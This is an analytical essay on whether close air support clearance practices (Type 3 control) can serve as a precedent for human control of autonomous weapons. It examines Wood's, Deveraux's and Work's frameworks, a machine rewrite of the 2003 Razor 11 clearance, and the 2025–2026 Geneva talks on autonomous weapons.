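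The reply works against anyone who claims that a human must choose every individual target, but it is weaker support for using a machine under Type 3. Phalanx defends ships against incoming missiles and can reportedly track six at once, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament. An anti-ship missile has nobody aboard, and a crew has very little time to stop it. US policy also treats defensive systems as a special case. War on the Rocks reports that it exempts autonomous systems protecting bases and ships from the additional review by senior officials that some other autonomous weapons need.

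Homing weapons used against ground targets are a closer comparison, but they usually search a small area for a few seconds. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the stretch of road at random, on average one an hour. The chance that at least one arrives is about 0.6 per cent during a 20-second missile flight, 15 per cent during a ten-minute Type 3 window, and 86 per cent during a two-hour patrol by a loitering munition. A pilot who looks before each release cuts the time in which a vehicle could arrive unseen to a few seconds for each bomb. A machine that checks the road again before each attack could do the same, but only if it can recognise a civilian vehicle.

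### Human mistakes and machine refusals

Another reply is that people identify targets badly, so it is unfair to expect a machine to be perfect. Misidentification caused about half of US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and CNA recommends that governments focus more on preventing attacks on the wrong targets and less on processes such as human control. If a machine hit fewer civilians than a crew under the same clearance, it would be strange to prefer the crew because it was human.

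Comparing crews with machines requires an error rate for each, on similar targets in similar places. CNA's figure of one half is the share of the harm that came from misidentification. It doesn't show how often crews misidentified what they looked at.

Software can also block an attack. Wood suggests loading a weapon with a list of markings that it must never attack. At Nasiriyah, software that reliably recognised an American amphibious assault vehicle would have stopped the attack on Charlie Company, whatever the controller believed. So removing the crew takes away a second human judge, but not always a second check. This check covers only what the software's designers thought to include. They would almost certainly include their own side's vehicles, but might well leave out brightly coloured clothes.

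### Wood's case for control without oversight

Wood argues that a weapon can remain under meaningful human control even if nobody can contact it after launch. Many states and campaigners use this standard to judge whether people are sufficiently in charge of a weapon, though they dispute what it requires. On Wood's account, deployers exercise control by choosing where and when the weapon operates, which sensors it uses, what a target must look like and how confident the software must be. An anti-tank weapon, for example, may be unacceptable in farming country by day but acceptable at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are unlikely to be on their machines. Each choice rules out some of what the weapon could otherwise do, until, in Wood's view, it becomes an extension of the deployer's will.

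Wood compares this to a grenade thrown into a building from which enemies are shooting. The soldier knows there may be civilians inside and can't recall the grenade, but nobody says the soldier lacks control of it. Control depends on the user understanding the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. He therefore excludes weapons that go on learning during a mission, and assumes deployers who are trying to obey the law.

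He is much more suspicious of software that recommends targets to people. A soldier who approves whatever it suggests has left the judgment to the software. This is a fair warning that a separate "cleared hot" for each attack may not be adequate supervision.

Wood defends weapons that nobody can override, which is more than a Type 3 precedent requires. But his standard for control is low. He accepts that a soldier who fires blindly into the air controls the rifle, while using it with gross negligence. A commander could therefore control an autonomous weapon in this sense and still be unreasonable to launch it. For a controller beside the troops, whether the launch is reasonable is a harder question than whether the weapon is under control.

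Wood's reply to two other philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, has a similar gap. They argue that a system under meaningful human control must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, which they think autonomous weapons can't do. Wood answers that the law has never required a weapon to respond to reasons. That is true of a bomb, but under Type 3 the crew responds to reasons on the spot, so the practice offered as a precedent has the feature that Wood says a weapon can do without.

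### Control over each attack

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted it to apply to "individual attacks". Human Rights Watch agrees, arguing that control over an overall operation is not enough. A person who decides on each attack can weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage at the time, and can be identified as having made the decision. Neither reason depends on machines being bad at recognising tanks. Many campaigners also hold that leaving a machine to decide whether someone dies violates human dignity, even if it makes no mistakes.

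This seems to rule out Type 3 as a model for machines and leave Type 2, but Wood objects that the law of war uses "attack" for something larger than a single strike. On that reading, a commander who clears an engagement of eight bombs may have exercised control over one attack, though close air support doctrine would count as many as eight. A treaty that required control over each attack without defining "attack" would leave both sides free to claim that Type 3 complied.

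The strictest demands for human control would also rule out close air support as crews practise it now. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed in 2014 that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, whose stones could not be stopped after launch. A controller who clears a bomb through cloud on a scout's report doesn't have full awareness either. The demand makes better sense as a reason to limit how far in advance a person may authorise an attack.

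Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing for the same committee, are more flexible. By default they want a human to choose the target, as at Sharkey's levels 1 and 2. They would allow level 3, where a human approves a target the program has selected, for known military objectives and for places where a human has confirmed that there are no civilians. They might accept level 4, where a person can only abort the attack, for defending occupied sites and vehicles, but they would never accept level 5. The company at the wood is occupying a position under fire, so its commander might claim the exception for level 4. But their examples are Phalanx and similar defences against incoming weapons, and attacking a column two kilometres away would be a much broader use of the exception.

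Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) questions the emphasis on the last moment before an attack. She attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than fifty military practitioners. In NATO's targeting process, political leaders approve sets of targets before the military cycle begins. Staffs then develop and check individual targets, match weapons to them, assign forces, carry out the mission and assess the result. People exercise control at every stage, and by one estimate she cites, intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. She wants the debate to examine autonomous targeting as a whole, including the software that helps produce target lists, and warns that poorly considered automation could cause an unacceptable loss of control at those earlier stages too.

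Her account supports Type 3 as a precedent insofar as the controller's clearance is only the last of many human decisions. But in close air support, fewer decisions come before the clearance. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that control at the planning stage helps little against targets of opportunity, which nobody knew about during planning, and most immediate requests for air support concern such targets. Before a strike on a headquarters, a staff may have weeks to study the building and the streets around it. At the wood, the company commander, the controller and the crew have to do that work in the minutes before the first bomb, and under Type 3 the crew continues it until the last bomb. An autonomous weapon with the same area and time limits would therefore have far less human judgment behind it at the wood than at the headquarters.

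## What a bounded clearance for autonomous weapons would have to specify

A controller who wanted to give an autonomous weapon a Type 3 clearance would have to write down much of what a crew does without instructions. The 2003 Razor 11 clearance, for example, let a flight of jets attack a mechanised company north of a river for ten minutes, within nine limits, and left all other decisions to the pilots.

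The table rewrites it for an uncrewed aircraft with guided bombs. The figures are invented where the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave none.

| Razor 11 in 2003 | Order to the weapon | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Razor 11 only | This aircraft, and no more than eight bombs | Coded messages and a counter |
| 45 to 55 minutes past the hour | No impact before minute 45 or after minute 55 | Clock |
| North of the river, near grid NB 922556 | Every aim point inside a box 600 metres wide that runs 500 metres north from the bank | Navigation system |
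| Right of the line from Mazda, heading 300 to 320 degrees | The same, for the aircraft's track and the bomb's path | Navigation system |
| A mechanised company in the open | At least three armoured vehicles of listed types, over 100 metres from any building | Recognition software |
| Laser code 1111 | No release unless the seeker detects a spot with this code | Laser seeker |
| Exit south to Mazda | Return to Mazda after minute 55 or the eighth bomb | Clock, counter and navigation system |

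### Limits of position and time

The controller has to define the window, the box and the headings more exactly for software than for a pilot. A window that closes at minute 55 could limit the time of release or the time of impact. If it limits impact, a bomb that falls for 17 seconds, as from the jet at 1,500 metres, must be released by 54 minutes 43 seconds. A heading could mean the direction the nose points or the aircraft's track over the ground. In a crosswind of 20 metres per second, these differ by nearly six degrees for a jet flying at 200 metres per second, more than a quarter of the permitted band.

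The river is harder to translate because it stood in for the position of friendly troops. The crews had to stay north of it because those troops were to the south, and a pilot who knows this can judge a bomb near the bank by where the troops are. For a machine, the controller should set two limits, one that keeps all aim points north of the bank and one that keeps bombs a stated distance from every reported friendly position. Moving the line north to allow for fragments could exclude the target, which was 100 metres from a bridge and so probably close to the water.

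All of these checks depend on accurate data about the aircraft's position. If an enemy jams GPS, the aircraft may have to rely on inertial navigation, which typically drifts by about one nautical mile an hour. After ten minutes, its position could be off by 300 metres, half the width of the box. The order must therefore set a maximum position error beyond which the aircraft may not release anything.

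Software could also catch contradictions that people miss. The 2003 script seems to give two positions for the friendly troops, 2.3 kilometres apart. A program that plotted both could flag the discrepancy, prompt the controller to confirm which was right, and show that one of the permitted headings passes directly over the south-eastern position.

### How far the weapon may search

The 2003 clearance set no northern limit, but a pilot could be trusted not to fly off in search of other targets. For an autonomous weapon, the size of the search area matters more than almost any other figure in the clearance.

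Suppose the vehicles drive off at 30 kilometres an hour when the window opens. They could leave the box within about a minute. If the order ends at the edge of the box, the attack stops and the company escapes. If the weapon may follow, the area it has to search is

A = ½π(vT)²

where v is the vehicles' speed and T is the time since somebody last knew their position. The half is there because the river closes off the south. After ten minutes the vehicles could be five kilometres away, and the area is 39 square kilometres, about 130 times the size of the box.

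The number of non-target vehicles the weapon may meet grows in proportion to the area. Suppose the district has one vehicle per ten square kilometres that looks somewhat like an armoured carrier, and the weapon would attack one in five of those it met. The expected number of wrong attacks is then 0.006 in the box and 0.8 in the larger area.

American designers have faced this trade-off before. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes several such weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the think tank CNAS. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, fielded in the early 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The formula uses the same reasoning. No US ship ever fired the missile in combat.

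LOCAAS, a small flying munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers, could search a kill box of 62 square miles (160 square kilometres). It passed its tests, but Work reports that the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared unintended attacks, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy a new weakness to exploit.

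By contrast, US forces used the CBU-105 in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 submunitions that each search for an armoured vehicle, ideally within an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, about 0.07 square kilometres. US policy treats it as semi-autonomous because a person has already chosen the group of vehicles. The Razor 11 box, at 0.3 square kilometres, is much closer in size to this area than to LOCAAS's search area. A clearance that let the weapon follow the company for ten minutes would allow a search area about a quarter as large as LOCAAS's.

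### Limits that need recognition

The controller cannot simply tell a machine to attack "a mechanised company in the open", because the order has to name things a sensor can measure. The older American weapons compared each object with a stored library of approved targets and attacked only those that matched. This is a safe default for unfamiliar objects, but it does not distinguish between two vehicles that look alike. The law of war protects armoured ambulances, for example, but they often have the same hull as the carriers they travel with, though a pilot who flew low enough might see the red cross.

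Counting vehicles does not solve this either. Deveraux imagines loitering munitions over an enemy supply route, with orders to attack when three or more vehicles travel together or when the software recognises a bulk fuel carrier. An aid convoy would meet the first condition, and a civilian petrol tanker would meet the second. He suggests adding time limits and having operators watch when they can. But the rule is safe only if civilians are not using the road, which the commander has to find out before launch.

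Using a laser to mark targets would avoid much of the problem. In the 2003 script, the reconnaissance team pointed its laser at the southernmost vehicle. If the aircraft may release only when its seeker detects that laser, the team can choose each vehicle by moving the spot and refuse one by switching the laser off. The software then does not have to recognise anything, and somebody still looks at each target before the bomb is released. This requires a team close enough to see the enemy and able to give the task its attention for the whole ten minutes. This version of the order would hardly need an autonomous weapon, but it would preserve most of what makes the original acceptable.

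### What the pilot did without being told

The Razor 11 script had no instruction for the pilots to hold their fire if a school bus drove into the staging area. A programmer can turn some unspoken conditions like this one into instructions.

| What a pilot might notice | Possible instruction | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian car beside the target | No release if any vehicle or person outside the target list is within 200 metres of the aim point | People under cover or inside a building |
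| Crews giving themselves up | No release on a vehicle whose crew has climbed out | Soldiers who signal surrender from inside |
| A scene that has changed | No release if the view differs too much from the picture taken at clearance | Changes outside the camera's view |
| A vehicle already knocked out | One bomb per vehicle without a new clearance | A damaged vehicle that is still firing |

The first bomb complicates detecting change, which otherwise looks the easiest of these because the software does not have to understand what has changed. The bomb leaves smoke, a crater and a burning vehicle, which change the scene more than anything else in the ten minutes. A strict rule would therefore end the attack after one bomb, while a rule loose enough to allow for the damage might miss the school bus. The controller could have the aircraft send a new picture after each bomb and wait for approval,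 but that would be Type 2 control.

Each stopping rule also stops some attacks wrongly. If it does so 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false stop in eight attacks is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. After each false stop, the controller has to decide whether the attack should continue, and if the radio is down, the attack ends. That matters little when the target is the column on the open road, but it could be fatal for a friendly company about to be overrun, and the commander would be tempted to switch the rule off.

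Surrender is the hardest condition to specify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not risk unlawful attacks on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence. The rewritten Razor 11 order would comply with that ban, since it lists only vehicles. But the target was a company of infantry, and the order would not protect soldiers who got out and stood beside their carriers with their hands up.

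Pilots do not notice everything, and they look less carefully when they are tired or under fire. Software would apply its rules as strictly before the eighth bomb as before the first, but this is an advantage only in conditions that somebody has foreseen.

### Replacing the readback, correlation and reports

A machine can read back every number in its orders without a copying error. The controller should receive the values loaded in the bomb itself. Even an exact readback does not protect against a wrong order, such as the one that apparently gave the B-52 the controller's own position north of Kandahar.

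A better substitute would check the order against other information. The aircraft could refuse any target within a set distance of a known friendly position, including the position of the device that sent the order. This rule would probably have prevented the Kandahar bombing. It would have prevented the Nasiriyah attack only if Charlie Company's location had been in the system, and the controller did not know that location either.

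For correlation, it would be safer for the aircraft to send its picture unmarked, have the controller mark the targets, and let the software compare those marks with its own selection. If the picture arrived with the chosen vehicles already outlined, a busy controller might approve the outlines without checking them. Suppose eight vehicles are in view and five are the target. Software picking five at random would match the controller's choice only once in 56 attempts, so a match would be good evidence that the software had selected the vehicles the controller intended. The controller would still need other information to establish that they were enemy vehicles.

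An autonomous aircraft could easily automate the crew's "commencing engagement" and "engagement complete" reports, and could also send a message for every release without using the voice radio. Its "engagement complete" report would need to include more than a pilot's does, because the controller would want to know how many bombs were left, where each one went, and whether the aircraft had made its weapons safe.

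The order also has to specify what the aircraft does if it loses contact with the controller. Under Type 3 control, a crew that loses its radio may continue attacking. A machine's permission could instead expire unless the controller's equipment renewed it, say every 60 seconds. With one attack every 75 seconds, the aircraft could drop at most one more bomb after the link failed, compared with as many as eight under a ten-minute permission. But an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link, which is one reason armed forces want autonomous weapons that work without it. A commander has to choose between these risks before launch, and the choice should depend on who else might enter the area.

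### Deveraux's four pillars

Besides clearances for particular attacks, Type 3 control depends on schooling for controllers and on commanders delegating authority under known rules. Deveraux, a US Army officer, built his framework for autonomous weapons on four such "pillars", each with a counterpart in close air support.

| Pillar | Deveraux's proposal | Close air support |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | One organisation owns training and doctrine; operators earn a formal skill qualification | Controllers graduate from a school, pass evaluations and must keep practising |
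| Authority | Release authority varies by theatre and weapon, from joint task force down to brigade or perhaps battalion | The lowest-level supported commander, who delegates it for specific engagements |
| Restrictions | A few general bans, plus a planning checklist for each mission | Limits in each clearance, which the crew reads back |
| Accountability | Investigations, mission reports and perhaps a shared database of mishaps | The supported commander answers for every weapon; inquiries follow accidents |

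He never mentions close air support, its controllers or the three types of control. His phrase "terminal control" sounds like terminal attack control but refers to what happens to a weapon after somebody has activated it. He comes closest when he proposes that operators train as joint fires observers do, with classroom study and evaluated simulated missions. That is an odd choice, because observers may relay targets but may not clear a weapon release. The controllers' course, which requires practice with real aircraft, would be a closer model.

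Deveraux also leaves out the rule that controllers lose their currency when they stop practising. A machine needs an equivalent rule, tied more to software changes than to time elapsed. If an update changed how the weapon recognised armoured vehicles, operators' experience with the earlier version could mislead them, so both the weapon and its operators would need testing again.

On authority, Deveraux argues that if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, the planning meets the US requirement for appropriate human judgment. In close air support, even if the staff has approved the target, the controller must still correlate it with the crew and give a clearance when the aircraft arrives. At the wood, the company commander could authorise a jet to attack the two vehicles but probably not an autonomous weapon, since Deveraux would place that power at battalion level or above.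 He warns that reserving it for the highest levels of command would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one.

His general policy would mainly forbid things, such as attacks on people or on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones. The checklist would specify what each mission allows, including flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time the weapon may operate without human contact. The checklist is much closer to a Type 3 clearance. General bans cannot cover every mistake, so the safer rule for software is to forbid anything the order does not list.

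Deveraux also assumes that the first systems will stay far from friendly troops and civilians, to avoid accidents and build confidence. That would exclude nearly all close air support and allow only something like the kill boxes of 2003. One of his scenarios sends weapons deep into enemy territory to hunt for command posts, which software might recognise as tents with heavy radio emissions. He accepts that many of these strikes would go unobserved.

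Unobserved strikes weaken the fourth pillar because a database of mishaps contains only those that somebody has noticed. He wants units to investigate weapons that behave unexpectedly, but a weapon that correctly followed a mistaken order would not be investigated on those grounds. In Zabul, for example, the bombs went where the crew sent them. He also suggests a report on every mission, whether or not anything seemed wrong. This would be more likely to reveal such errors, provided somebody looked at the ground afterwards.

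In another scenario, small drones protect a ground unit by flying into enemy aircraft and drones. An operator supervises them with a tablet, but if the enemy was about to overrun the unit, the commander could end that supervision so that the operator could join the fight. In close air support, a commander in the same emergency may accept more danger by passing initials, but the controller keeps talking to the aircraft. Deveraux notes that telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones may be difficult, so the unit's drones could attack the jets that had come to help it.

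### Judgment, environment and supervision

Work proposes seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions. Deveraux quotes his argument that the use of a weapon meets the standard of human judgment if it is tied directly to a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. Work thinks control over every step would burden operators too much.

Almost any Type 3 clearance would pass this test, and so would a clearance for a kill box, so the test does little to distinguish them. The controller at Nasiriyah also deliberately decided to attack what he believed was a lawful target. The test establishes who is responsible for an attack but does not require that person to be adequately informed.

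*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, identifies the core problem as the user not knowing exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where, because the environment triggers it. The report calls for combining three kinds of control measure.

- Limits on the weapon cover its targets, task, area, duration and effects, and include ways to deactivate it. These match the attack restrictions of a Type 3 clearance.
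- Control of the environment means using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- Human supervision lets the user watch and intervene, as a controller does by following the attacks and keeping the power to abort.

Close air support offers little precedent for controlling the environment. A commander can keep friendly troops away, as in the B-52 example, where the company was to wait until the bombing ended. But the 9-line brief has no line for civilians, and the controller usually cannot close a road. Under Type 3, the crew makes up for this by looking for civilians. If a machine cannot understand what it sees as well as the crew can, somebody has to make sure beforehand that the box is clear of civilians and stays clear. That is possible for a headquarters compound or a stretch of desert, but a road beside a farm would need troops at both ends.

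Boulanin and colleagues would require the user to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. US doctrine uses the same phrase for positive identification, where it applies to the target at the time of the attack. But the user of an autonomous weapon needs reasonable certainty about its effects for as long as it operates after launch.

### Consent for an uncrewed wingman

Frank Kendall has described a pilot "calling plays" for the US Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen, its collaborative combat aircraft. This description leaves open how much a play permits, so it does not place the aircraft on the Type 1 to 3 scale. A pilot who approves one release at a named target is acting much like a Type 2 controller. An instruction to attack any air defence radar in a block of airspace for ten minutes would be a wide Type 3 clearance. Type 1 hardly applies, since few pilots could watch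 a wingman's flight path and the target by eye while flying.

Close air support would involve two consents, because the ground controller would clear the attack and the pilot would then pass some form of permission to the uncrewed wingman. Present radio calls do not fit this arrangement. A controller who cleared a whole flight without knowing that two of its four aircraft were uncrewed could clear those two by accident. For attacks on coordinates, the doctrine would have to say whether the pilot reads back the numbers for the wingmen. If the pilot needed three seconds to relay an abort, the period in which the controller could not save the target in the Hellfire example would grow from 33 seconds to 36.

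DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested the digital part of such a system. In its Persistent Close Air Support programme, controllers used tablets to send targets to an aircraft and agree on the weapon and the attack without reading everything aloud. DARPA had originally considered an A-10 that could fly without a pilot, but the weapons tests in 2015 used crewed A-10s and an MV-22 Osprey. The programme is therefore a precedent for digital correlation, but not for an uncrewed aircraft releasing weapons on a controller's clearance.

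### What US policy requires

As Work describes it, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons mainly sets broad policy and a process for senior officials to approve or reject new uses of autonomy. According to Deveraux, several undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before developers may go ahead. He counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in the short document and finds almost no guidance on when a commander may launch such a weapon.

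Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a target group that a person can select, but a type of tank is not. The rewritten Razor 11 order lists types of vehicle, so without its laser limit the order would probably make the weapon autonomous.

These rules date from 2023, and the 90-day update that the presidential memorandum ordered may already have changed them.

### The draft limits in Geneva

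States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts worked from a draft that its chair revised repeatedly. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), proposes limits much like those of a Type 3 clearance. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements for a weapon operating on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's intervention, for instance by learning as it goes.

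The 2003 Razor 11 clearance would have failed this standard because it did not limit the number of attacks. In other respects the draft is looser than close air support, where a controller keeps the power to abort in every type of control. The GGE on LAWS asked that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so a weapon nobody could recall might comply if it shut itself down after ten minutes. The draft also leaves every figure to the user, who could set the duration at ten minutes or ten hours.

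The draft's definition is wider than the American one because a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. A weapon restricted to five specified vehicles might therefore count as semi-autonomous under American policy but still fall under the rules proposed in Geneva.

By the summer of 2026 the text had changed. The ICRC welcomed a draft report that required human judgement and control and included specific measures to implement it, but objected that the draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a target only while it carries troops, and a weapon with an hour-old order might still attack it after the soldiers have got off and families have got on. (The December draft uses the phrase "military objects", which the ICRC evidently read as meaning objects that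 are military by nature.) This may be the most useful restriction for a Type 3 clearance to a machine, because a tank would still be a military objective at the end of the clearance window.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. A few days later its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a meeting preparing the treaty's review conference. In an automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and said they specify how people are to exercise control. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. According to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the text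 is non-binding and Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment. The December wording is therefore better evidence of what states were discussing than of what they accepted.

Some states also read the result narrowly. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Under that reading, a government could call almost any time and area limit sufficient.

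The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", and Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that the conference settled on "develop" instead. About 100 countries had supported binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can also block a protocol in 2028.

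Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had called for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October. No treaty currently fixes a maximum area, duration or number of attacks for an autonomous weapon. A commander who gave one the Razor 11 order would be bound by the general law of war, national policy and any limits in the order itself.
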